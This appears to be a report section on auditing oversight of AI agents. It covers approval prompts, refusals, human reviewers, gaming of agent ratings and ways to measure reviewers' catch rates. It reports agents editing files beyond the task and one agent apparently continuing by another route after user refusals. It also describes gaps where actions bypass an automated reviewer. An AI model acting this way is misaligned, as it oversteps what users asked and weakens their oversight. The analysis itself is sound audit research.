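Salerno and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, has some of the clearest examples of agents doing more than their users wanted without violating their permissions. The researchers held 18 interviews between June and August, usually lasting 30 to 45 minutes. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, and 13 were at companies with more than 500 staff. The researchers grouped the answers into themes, which they used to write a survey of 115 people. They recruited participants through their own contacts, social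 media and referrals.

One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the project's README. Both agents stayed within their permissions, which set out where they could act, but the users also wanted them to keep to the task.

An auditor who tested only whether an agent stays inside its permitted folders would pass both of these. A better test is to give the agent a narrow task with broad permissions and list every change the task didn't call for. The approved action can also differ from the one that runs. A third interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. To check for this, the auditor can compare what the prompt displayed with what ran, including any script the command loaded.

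The study doesn't show how common these problems are. The researchers dropped a survey question about unexpected behaviour after a trial run because its fixed answers were too restrictive, so the examples come from a few people's memories. The volunteers may also have had stronger opinions or worse experiences than most users. The survey does suggest that many people are unsure what their agents are doing. Although 73% of respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, 62.6% expressed doubts about whether agents did what they claimed to do.

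### Refusals that do not hold

The interviewee who got an unexpected action also refused several requests while debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, apparently by a route the refusals hadn't covered.

That isn't necessarily a bypass. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, and the other way may be acceptable. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was. This is hard to judge partly because "no" is ambiguous. A user who stops an agent from opening a password file may object only to that step, or may not want the agent to do anything that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users choose between the two.

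An auditor can test whether a refusal takes effect by checking the outcome. For example, the auditor might tell the agent that a test folder must survive, refuse the request to delete it, let the agent finish, and then check whether the folder still exists. The approval log isn't enough, because it would show a refusal whether or not the agent deleted the folder.

One run isn't enough, since the same agent may behave differently each time. If a refusal holds in all of n independent runs, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as

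1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. After 20 clean runs this is about 14%, and it takes roughly 300 to bring it down to 1%. Even then, the result applies only to the tasks and the version that the auditor tested.

### Reviewers who cannot refuse

Some organisations name a person who must approve an agent's riskier actions, such as changes to a live database. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that this person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. The organisation also has to assign the role explicitly, train the person and give them time. Otherwise the person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

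Time is the easiest of these to audit. Suppose agents send a reviewer 400 requests a day, and reviewing each one properly takes 33 seconds, as it did with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Reviewing them all would take about three hours and 40 minutes. A reviewer with only an hour could get through 109. Deadlines make this worse, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described almost abandoning review when work was due in three hours.

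To check a reviewer's knowledge, the auditor can pick some past approvals and ask the reviewer what each action changed and what could have gone wrong. Authority is harder to assess, but the auditor can check whether the work stopped after past refusals or a manager overruled the reviewer. A reviewer who has never refused may never have had a bad request, so the auditor can also ask who can overrule them and whether a refusal counts against their targets.

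### Why organisations keep controls that don't work

Documented controls can fail to take effect without anyone acting in bad faith. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) tries to explain why organisations have so many formal procedures with little connection to their daily work. It argues that procedures bring legitimacy as well as results. An organisation that adopts the structures its society considers proper finds it easier to attract resources and fend off claims of negligence, whether or not the structures work. But following them closely often gets in the way of the job, so organisations keep the formal structures, let people work in their own way, and avoid close inspection, which would put the mismatch on record. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling.

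A company using agents could easily end up with an approval policy that does not take effect. A customer insists that a person approve the agents' actions, so the company writes a policy. The agents then have to run unattended for hours to meet deadlines, so engineers give them broad standing permissions. The policy still exists, the engineers are doing what their managers want, and no one has much reason to count how many actions a person reviewed.

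Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling where outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but inspecting what a school has taught is much harder. An approval prompt is more like the school, because the buyer can see the prompt but not the share of dangerous actions it stops. If developers routinely published catch rates, buyers could judge the prompts more easily. Anthropic published an unflattering catch rate for human approval, although it had a replacement for human approval ready. Meyer and Rowan's paper is a theoretical argument based largely on bodies such as schools and hospitals, so applying it to agents is only a plausible guess.

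Vague laws can encourage the same behaviour. In a 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, which left employers to work out what compliance meant. Employers responded with policies and grievance procedures. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe in *When organizations rule* (2011) how these became symbols of compliance, first within organisations and later in court. The danger of this symbolic compliance is that the symbol can replace evidence of actual compliance.

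Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, looked for this in a representative sample of US federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the mere presence of such structures as evidence against discrimination. This doesn't prove that the judges' reasoning changed the outcome, since employers with good procedures may have discriminated less. But a judge who doesn't examine the procedures can't tell which employers have good ones.

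A requirement for "human oversight" of AI leaves similar room for interpretation. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because the human reviewer provides a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on frontline staff rather than on the agency or the vendor.

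Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead. Green's evidence about government caseworkers may not apply to programmers overseeing agents, because the jobs are very different. The demand for evidence applies more easily. A company that relies on approval prompts for safety could reasonably have to show that its reviewers catch dangerous actions.

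### What websites do after a refusal

Cookie banners are a useful comparison because researchers have measured what happens after people reject cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to track them. Many sites ask for consent through third-party software that is supposed to block the cookies a visitor rejects.

For *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (2025), Tang, Bui and Shin built a program that opens a site's cookie menu, rejects everything it can, visits more pages and records which cookies the browser still sends. In October 2024 they ran it ten times from each of eight regions and analysed consent on 1,312 sites. Depending on the region, 81% to 88% of sites still used at least one cookie the program had rejected. At least 90% used cookies the menu didn't list, so visitors had no way to refuse them.

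This was a demanding test, because one rejected cookie in any of the ten rounds counted against a site. The sites also used consent software from only a few brands. Tang and colleagues add that ignoring a refusal isn't always illegal, since European law allows some data processing without consent. But Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, which studied 97,000 sites popular in the European Union. Of those that offered a way to reject cookies, 65.4% probably collected data after a refusal.

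These controls often fail for mundane reasons. Consent software can block a tracking script only if the site's developer has labelled the script correctly and loaded the consent software first. When Tang and colleagues rejected performance cookies on Scientific American's website, Google Analytics cookies still loaded. The team found that sites had left scripts outside the consent software's control, which is similar to an approval step that covers only some of the ways an agent can act. Commercial incentives also contribute, since some consent software helps sites test which banner gets the most acceptances.

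Privado AI (2026) scanned 250 heavily visited sites in California, France and the UK in June 2026. It reports that 48% had misconfigured Google Consent Mode, the setting that passes a visitor's choice to Google's advertising system, and were sending personal data to Google Ads despite an opt-out. Privado AI sells software for finding such faults, so it benefits when the problem looks large. Its figure is lower than the academic figures but covers only one type of fault.

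A percentage of failing sites doesn't show how much tracking a refusal prevents. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, measured this in May 2026 by visiting sites from the UK and counting tracker requests, which are messages from the browser to known tracking services:

| Per site | Before any choice | After accepting | After rejecting |
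|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracker requests | 43.4 | 218.5 | 44.5 |
| Median tracker requests | 16 | 51 | 18 |
| Average cookies | 12.7 | 50.6 | 12.8 |

On 62% of the 602 sites where the crawler managed to reject cookies, it recorded more tracker requests after the refusal than before any choice. Some of this may be ordinary variation between visits, since the number fell on 18% of sites. The average site made 43 tracker requests before any choice, about as many after a refusal, and five times as many after acceptance. Refusing therefore prevents a great deal of tracking, but does little to reduce it below its initial level.

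These rates shouldn't be applied to AI agents. A website often earns money from the tracking that a visitor refuses, but an agent's developer gains nothing from a wiped drive. The developer does benefit, though, when agents finish tasks with fewer interruptions. Agents are also harder to test, because a mislabelled script tends to load on every visit until someone fixes it, while an agent can respond to each refusal in a new way. A clean test is therefore less reassuring for an agent.

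Cookies are also easier to audit than agents. Tang and colleagues' first scan covered 10,436 sites from eight regions in 40 hours, because the evidence passes through the visitor's own browser. Many of an agent's actions take place on other companies' servers, and testing them safely requires disposable accounts and data. An average is informative for tracking, where the harm builds up in small amounts, but less so for agents, where one refusal that fails to take effect could matter more than a thousand that work.

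### The case for documenting controls anyway

When a company documents a control, outsiders can hold the company to it. A buyer can more easily complain that an agent ran a refused action, when the manual promised it wouldn't, than that the agent is "unsafe". Regulators have enforced people's privacy choices in much the same way. California fined the cosmetics retailer Sephora $1.2 million for ignoring a standard opt-out signal sent by browsers, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. Clifton (2026) notes in *Are Swedish Companies Respecting Your Choice to Reject Tracking?* that Disney paid $2.75 million for failing to honour opt-outs, and that France fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million over cookies and advertising without valid consent.

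Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) extends Edelman's argument about symbolic compliance to privacy, using interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendors. Waldman concludes that training, audits and paper trails are standing in for real protection. Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer, replied in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) that it is a "false conclusion" that privacy assessments aren't working. Critics of symbolic compliance can underrate the effect of such controls, because interviews can reveal a box-ticking attitude but can't measure how much worse privacy protection would be without them.

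Clarke and Mehrnezhad's results show that an imperfect control can still help. They could compare accepting with rejecting on 590 sites, and rejecting led to fewer tracker requests on 451 of them, the same number on 101 and more on 38. An auditor who failed every site with any tracking after a refusal would miss most of this benefit. Similarly, an approval prompt that stops 8% of dangerous actions is better than no prompt if everything else stays the same.

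If the prompt makes people feel safe enough to give agents riskier work, its benefit could disappear. With 8% protection, an increase of only about 9% in dangerous actions would cancel it out (1 ÷ 0.92 = 1.087), though whether people react that strongly is unknown. A weak control can also displace a better one. The legal scholar Kate Klonick argues in *Ban Cookie Banners* that banners have crowded out stronger reforms by letting governments point to something visible. For agents, the neglected alternative might be a sandbox or reversible deletions, though this is less of a concern for products that already pair prompts with a sandbox.

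The argument about accountability also depends on someone checking whether the controls work. French investigators looked at what Shein's site did with cookies, whereas some of the judges in Krieger and colleagues' study accepted an employer's procedures without examining them. A company buying an agent can do its own checking if the contract specifies the documented behaviour and lets the company test it after each major update.

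## Why ranking products by visible controls invites gaming

Unlike a buyer's own test of an agent, a public ranking changes the products it measures, because developers can see what earns credit and adjust. If a ranking gives credit for approval prompts, developers will probably add more of them. Whether this makes users safer depends largely on what the developers would otherwise have worked on.

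### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in 1976 that once test scores become the goal of teaching, they stop being a good guide to what pupils know and also distort the teaching.

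A measure can stop being informative without any product getting worse. Suppose 50 of 100 agents protect their users well. Before anyone ranks them, 40 of the good agents and 10 of the weak ones have approval prompts, so an agent with prompts has an 80% chance of being good. A ranking then gives credit for prompts, and every developer who lacked them adds them. All 100 agents now have prompts, so a buyer who uses prompts to pick a good agent has only a 50% chance of getting one.

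Ranking products by visible controls invites gaming because a developer whose product protects people poorly can easily add an approval prompt. If prompts were hard to add to such a product, they would still be a useful sign of protection after the ranking was introduced.

### Rewarding one task among several

Whether a ranking also makes products worse depends on what developers give up to rank higher. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

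A simplified version of the model fits developers of AI agents. Let x be the effort a developer puts into visible safety features and y the effort it puts into real protection. The developer chooses x and y, neither below zero, to maximise

ax + by − x²/2 − y²/2 − kxy

Here a is the reward for features and b is the reward for protection, which includes reputation, fear of lawsuits and the developer's own concern for its users. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. If k is positive, work on either features or protection raises the cost of the other, perhaps because the same engineers do both, and if k is negative, it lowers that cost.

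When both efforts are above zero, the best choices are

x = (a − kb) / (1 − k²)

y = (b − ka) / (1 − k²)

Now suppose that b is 0.4 and that a new ranking raises the reward for features from 0 to 0.6:

| How the two kinds of work interact | Features before | Features after | Protection before | Protection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| They don't interact (k = 0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
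| Features make protection cheaper (k = −0.5) | 0.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The same ranking cuts protection by two thirds in one case and raises it by three quarters in another. The argument that rankings backfire therefore depends on the sign of k. People who make that argument rarely explain why they think the two compete.

The size of the reward matters too. When k is 0.5, a reward of up to 0.2 for features changes nothing, because the developer still spends all its effort on protection. Above that, protection falls steadily and reaches zero when the reward is 0.8. A ranking is probably harmless when few buyers read it, but it could do real damage once large customers require a good position in it.

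Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how strongly to reward the task that can be measured. In this simplified version, if nobody can reward protection directly and the features are measured without error, the best reward for features is

a = v − kw

where v is the value of a unit of features and w the value of a unit of protection. Prompts have some value of their own, since they give people choices and leave records, so suppose v is 0.3 and w is 1. If features make protection cheaper (k = −0.5), the ranking should reward them generously, at 0.8. If the two compete (k = 0.5), the formula gives −0.2, so the ranking should give no credit for prompts even though users value them.

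In the extreme case, every hour spent on one task is taken from the other. Any reward for the measured task then drives effort on the unmeasured one to zero, so if the unmeasured task is essential, it is better to pay a fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder chasing the bonus would skimp on care and attention to detail, which are hard to put in a contract. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can safely reward speed.

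For AI agents, k could have either sign. A product has to intercept each action before it runs in order to ask for approval, and an automated reviewer needs the same interception. In Codex, for example, the work on prompts presumably made the automated reviewer easier to build. But once that interception exists, adding more prompts and approval settings does little to help engineers build a sandbox or make deletions reversible, and it takes up their time. So k is plausibly negative for a product's first approval prompt and positive for its tenth, though this is a guess.

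The model also omits two ways in which features could reduce protection. Extra prompts may wear out the user's attention, which does harm even if the prompts take no effort to build. A good ranking may reassure buyers who would otherwise ask harder questions, which lowers b. If b fell from 0.4 to 0.2, protection would halve even if the two kinds of work didn't interact.

### When a score can reward real effort

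Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote that a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Teaching would also have raised their scores, but giving them the answers was easier. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when a scoring rule can lead people to put in the effort it is meant to reward instead.

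In their model, a person divides limited effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features that an evaluator can see and combine into a score. The evaluator can't induce the desired activity if people could get better features by moving the same effort elsewhere. If they can't, some weighted sum of the features will induce it. A more elaborate formula never succeeds where every weighted sum fails, as long as both reward better features.

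Suppose that a ranking looks at two features, the number of documented controls and the result of a published test. A developer has an hour to spend, and these invented numbers show how much each activity would add:

| One hour spent on | Documented controls | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Building a reviewer that works | 1 | 2 |
| Adding superficial prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Tuning the product to the published test | 0 | 4 |

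If the ranking counts only documented controls, an hour of adding superficial prompts scores three times as much as an hour of building the reviewer. If the ranking also includes the test, and each point on it counts for more than each documented control, building the reviewer beats adding prompts, but tuning the product to the test beats both. Half an hour of superficial prompts and half an hour of tuning add 1.5 controls and 2 points, while an hour of building the reviewer adds 1 control and 2 points. No choice of weights can make building the reviewer score highest, so the ranking would have to change what it measures. If the testers kept their commands secret and an hour of tuning added only 1 point, the weighted sum would work again.

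The model assumes that the developer cares only about its score, which is too pessimistic for most companies. It also assumes that people always want a higher score, but many certifications are pass or fail. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies the pass-or-fail case, where people put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability. The paper also allows for people who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the features.

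Judging performance by a pass mark draws effort to those just below it. When England judged schools by how many pupils got at least a C in their exams, schools concentrated on pupils on the border between C and D. In 2016 the government switched its main measure to one that credits progress at every grade. A checklist for AI agents has a similar effect to the old measure, since a developer that already has one approval prompt gains nothing by improving it.

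### Emissions tests, privacy labels and crash tests

Volkswagen's diesel scandal is probably the best-known case of a company gaming a test. Software in the cars detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

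Fraud was only part of the problem, because the laboratory test was so predictable that manufacturers could design for it. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group whose road tests helped expose Volkswagen, reported that 15 modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit in real driving. Since September 2017, the European Union has also tested new models on the road with portable equipment. It first let them emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit and later lowered that to about 1.5 times.

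App privacy labels rely on developers to describe their own apps. Apple introduced them in its app store in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. In 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the labels of 40 popular apps in Google's store with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. Google objected that a privacy policy often covers all of a company's products while a label covers one app. Developers also make honest mistakes, often because they don't know what data a component from another company collects. Apple has since required the makers of many widely used components to declare this in a standard file, which helps developers avoid mistakes but doesn't stop them from lying. The discrepancies are therefore weak evidence of gaming, but they suggest that a rating based on developers' own descriptions will contain many errors.

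Crash tests have a much better record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, crashes cars and publishes ratings from "poor" to "good". In 2011 it compared its side-impact ratings with ten years of real crashes. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Safety-conscious people may still prefer cars with good ratings, but that seems unlikely to explain most of a difference this large.

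Manufacturers designed for these tests too. In 2012 the IIHS began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a rigid barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars in response. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings the next year, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating.

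Even the lopsided SUVs protected their drivers better than before, because the IIHS measured protection in a crash. A manufacturer can't strengthen the driver's side for the test and leave it weak on the road. Volkswagen, however, could turn its pollution controls off after the test, and an app developer could fill in a label without changing the app. An approval prompt is much more like the label, since a developer can add one without stopping any dangerous actions. A test that gives a reviewer dangerous commands and counts refusals is more like the crash test, although a developer could still tune the reviewer to the expected commands.

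### What current agent ratings credit

Some existing ratings give credit for approval as a visible feature. LatticeFlow, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, describes one such metric in *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions*. The operator of an application describes the application's tools and lists the actions that should need approval. A model then checks whether the description includes an approval step for each listed action, and the score is the share of those actions that have one.

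An operator can easily raise this score without adding protection. One of LatticeFlow's own examples scores a perfect 1.0 even though the agent can permanently close a customer's account without approval, because the operator didn't list that action. The omission appears in a note generated by the model, but the note doesn't affect the score. An operator with ten high-risk actions and approval steps for four would score 0.4, and could reach 1.0 by removing the other six from the list. It would have a reason to do this if it had to show the score to a customer, but not if it were using the metric to find gaps in its own product.

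The metric also relies on a description of the application, so it doesn't measure whether the step works or whether the person approving reads anything. An application with the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment could still get a perfect score.

AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, gives approval much less weight. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, reproduces the requirements as of July 15, 2026. Under requirement D003, which covers unsafe tool calls, companies should limit agents to approved functions, check each call's parameters, cap the rate and value of transactions, and log what the agent does. The requirement lists human approval for sensitive operations only among the things companies "may" do.

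A separate requirement, D004, calls for third parties to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. In AIUC's example of an agent that handles refunds, the testers try to make it take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. A company can therefore meet the standard without any approval prompts, and adding prompts doesn't excuse it from the test. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result supports roughly this approach, as long as companies can't tune their agents to the test.

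AIUC-1 has other weaknesses. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses its auditor, which agent to certify, and which tools the certified agent has. An auditor who wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient. Documentation alone can satisfy some judgement-based requirements on safety and society. For example, the July text of the requirements on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse asks companies to "implement or document" guardrails.

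Zeltser compares AIUC's position with that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Its founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. The IIHS is some evidence that insurers can be good raters, but it doesn't depend on car manufacturers for its income. The worry about scope may also be overstated, since the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that promotes security standards, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest.

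A third approach grades the strength of the evidence. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, rate one released version of an agent on 40 capabilities and place it on one of eight levels, from zero to seven "stripes". The capability closest to approval prompts is this:

> Actions with real-world effect wait for a person's approval, or are otherwise constrained

so that a mistake can't do serious harm. A sandbox or a spending limit can therefore earn the same credit as a prompt. This capability is also one of six that an agent must do adequately to get a second stripe, so a developer can't make up for a failure here with good documentation elsewhere.

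Several of the rules would make gaming harder. A safeguard that is off by default gets at most 1 out of 3, as does a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions. An agent can get more than two stripes only if developers or testers demonstrate the safety behaviours in actual runs. When Naik and colleagues applied the model to the code and documentation of 30 public agents, 17 got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 couldn't be placed because the AI models that judged them hadn't seen the necessary files. The judges in this trial never received the rule about safeguards that are off by default, which was added late.

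In the trial, the levels also depended on which evidence the judges saw. When judges saw the same evidence again, they gave 27 of the 30 agents the same level, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. A developer could exploit this by choosing which evidence the judges see. Naik and colleagues say that the levels aren't meant for public rankings or for deciding whether to deploy an agent. Even a high level wouldn't establish that people reliably catch dangerous actions, because runs could show that an action waits for approval without showing how often people refuse a dangerous one.

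*EEFA* (2026), a proposed framework for rating agents' ethics, has raters watch an agent in set scenarios and record its permissions, attempted actions, errors and requests for confirmation. They score each criterion from 0 to 2, and the agent must stay within its authorisation to get the top score. Asking for more confirmations doesn't raise the score by itself, which removes the simplest way to game the rating.

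*Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes scoring a personal agent by the value it delivers minus a penalty for the work it gives its user, including interruptions, time spent supervising and the difficulty of the decisions. If the value delivered stays the same, adding prompts or other human oversight always lowers the score. The penalty accounts for a real burden that safety checklists leave out, but it tempts developers to remove prompts rather than add them. Suppose that each unit of burden lowers the score by 0.5 points and that removing a prompt reduces the burden by 0.1 units. The penalty falls by 0.05 points, so the score rises unless the lost protection reduces the measured value by at least that much. If the test tasks contain few dangerous actions, the measured value will hardly change, and the developer will score higher by removing the prompt.

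The Cloud Security Alliance plans to add tests of controls for catastrophic risks to its AI assurance programme, rolling out from June 2026 to December 2027. According to TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls*, the tests will check whether agents can bypass human approval and whether rollback works under pressure. An approval prompt that is documented but not enforced should fail, though one that people approve without reading might pass.

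### Whether developers already game agent ratings

Gaming of agent rankings remains a prediction. There is no documented case of a developer adding an approval feature to an AI agent, or presenting one misleadingly, to gain a rating.

Rewards that would encourage gaming are starting to appear. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reports that since July 2026 companies certified under AIUC-1 have been able to display a trustmark in a registry that buyers use to compare security. Vendors also sell approval features as a way to satisfy auditors. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Reliability Controls* offers a package of rules for two of the standard's requirements, including one that blocks consequential actions that no person has approved. hoop.dev's *How to keep human-in-the-loop AI control and AI operational governance secure* lists faster audit preparation as a benefit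 of its approval product, alongside blocking unauthorised data transfers.

This marketing shows that some buyers want approval features partly for compliance, but not that the features are ineffective. A company that needs to pass an audit may buy a control that also works well, and Aguardic's rule would stop an unapproved payment whatever the buyer's motive.

Pressure can also come from inside a company. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, lets administrators stop staff from publishing an agent that has no defined step for human validation or approval (UiPath, 2026). Administrators can also require a minimum "agent score" before publication (UiPath, *September 2026*, 2026). An engineer with a deadline could satisfy the approval rule by adding a step that someone always clicks through. It is unknown whether engineers do this, but their company could find out by checking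 how often those steps lead to a refusal.

However, Claude Code and Cursor have both recently moved away from asking for approval every time. Developers would presumably keep prompts prominent if they earned much from them, but speed and convenience seem to sell better at present. In the model, the reward for visible features may still be too small to change what developers do.

The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because there has been little to game. The index by Staufer and colleagues gives no overall score, AgentStripes is a few months old at most, and AIUC-1 doesn't require prompts. Gaming is also hard to recognise from outside, since a prompt added to improve a rating looks the same as one added to protect people. The clearest sign would be many new approval features appearing soon after a major rating began to credit them, with no change in how many dangerous actions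 the products stopped. Detecting that would require measurements of protection from before the rating changed, and almost no developer publishes such measurements.

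## Scoring methods that are harder to game

To rank agents by protection, a rater usually has to measure it by following dangerous actions from a fresh installation to their outcome and counting what the reviewer blocks by mistake. Researchers have already tried most of these steps separately.

### Installation and coverage

The rater should buy the product through an ordinary account, accept the preselected options, and record the version, the plan and the mode the first session starts in. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's switch to auto mode did not reach terminal sessions on every plan until version 2.1.283. If two raters tested "the default" a few weeks apart, one could be testing a person's approval decisions and the other a classifier's.

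Products also change during a round of tests. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran their benchmark of coding agents on a single release of Claude Code. When a new model didn't work with that release, they tested it on a later one, kept the other models on the original, and recorded the exception. A ranking could likewise keep each product on one release during a round, record any exceptions, and move every product to its current release at the start of the next.

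The next step is to stage dangerous actions through every route the agent can use and count how many reach a reviewer. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on tasks that left the permitted scope unclear. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) never reached the classifier, because auto mode treated them as permitted file edits, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study. Every unsafe action among the 93 went ahead. A test that used only shell commands would have missed this gap. The 93 include safe edits, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, so the 36.8% isn't an estimate of the product's current coverage.

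Low coverage isn't always a fault, because a sandbox may block an action before any reviewer sees it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared several automated reviewers but left out the one in Codex. By default it examines only requests to go beyond the workspace, so most of the harms they staged would never have reached it. If s is the share of dangerous actions that a sandbox or fixed rule blocks outright, and coverage refers to the remaining actions, then

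protection = s + (1 − s) × coverage × catch rate × share of refusals that hold

Suppose the sandbox blocks half of the dangerous actions, 60% of the rest reach a reviewer, and the reviewer refuses 80% of those. If every refusal stops the action, the sandbox and reviewer together stop 74% of dangerous actions. Without the sandbox, the same reviewer would stop 48%.

The rater can also weight actions by how much harm they would do. If a wiped drive counts as 50 times as bad as a careless file edit, a reviewer that stops nine edits but misses one wiped drive scores 15% (9 ÷ 59) instead of 90%.

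### Planting dangerous requests

The rater measures the catch rate by planting known dangerous requests among ordinary ones. The US Transportation Security Administration does something similar when it projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the AI safety testing company Apollo Research, points out that clinical laboratories in the US have to process samples whose results the staff don't know. The paper proposes planting flaws in the work of AI companies' own agents to see how many get past both the automated monitors and the staff behind them.

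To test an approval prompt, the rater could recruit 200 people who use coding agents at work and give them real tasks that last an hour or more. Each session would include one prompt for a dangerous request that would not run even if approved. The rater would randomly place it either near the start or after 50 other prompts. Anthropic may not have randomized the placement in its experiment with 1,053 testers. The rater should also report how many people quit before their planted request appeared.

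Planting only one request per session is expensive, but planting more would change how people behave. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model that reviewed drafts for errors checked more of each draft when told errors were more common. People may well do the same. Pistillo and colleagues warn that even good seeded tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch real problems, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

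Small tests also leave a lot of sampling error. If a reviewer refuses 80 of 100 planted requests, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.078

so the true catch rate could easily be 72% or 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests. Two products with catch rates of 80% and 85% would need about 440 requests each before the gap even equalled its margin of error, so with 100 each they should share a rank. Splitting 200 people into early and late groups would probably be enough to detect a fall from 17% to 5%, but not one from 17% to 12%.

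Automated reviewers are much easier to test, because the rater can insert dangerous actions into thousands of recorded sessions. The rater must still define carefully what counts as a catch. OpenAI reports that the reviewer in Codex caught 96.1% of the hard cases in the MonitoringBench benchmark. A case counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in the session. Under that rule, a reviewer that refused 4% of actions at random would "catch" 87% of sessions with 50 actions (1 − 0.96⁵⁰ = 0.87). OpenAI's reviewer refuses only about 1% of requests in normal use, so chance probably explains little of its score. A ranking should still count only refusals of the dangerous action itself or of a step that leads to it.

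Someone also has to check the scoring before the results are published. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, and its automatic checker raised 31 findings that a blind human review rejected as false alarms.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

The test also needs harmless requests, including some that are hard to judge, to measure the false-block rate. Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in the company's own test. On Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, BestHub reports a false-block rate of 9.2% when the risk was low and 34.8% when it was high.

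Wu, Chen and colleagues made the harmless requests in their test as hard as the dangerous ones. They wrote 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and gave each task a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Blocking the twin is therefore always a mistake. They also built Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox, shows its reviewer what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer refuses.

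| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with substitute models | 62.7% | 3.9% |
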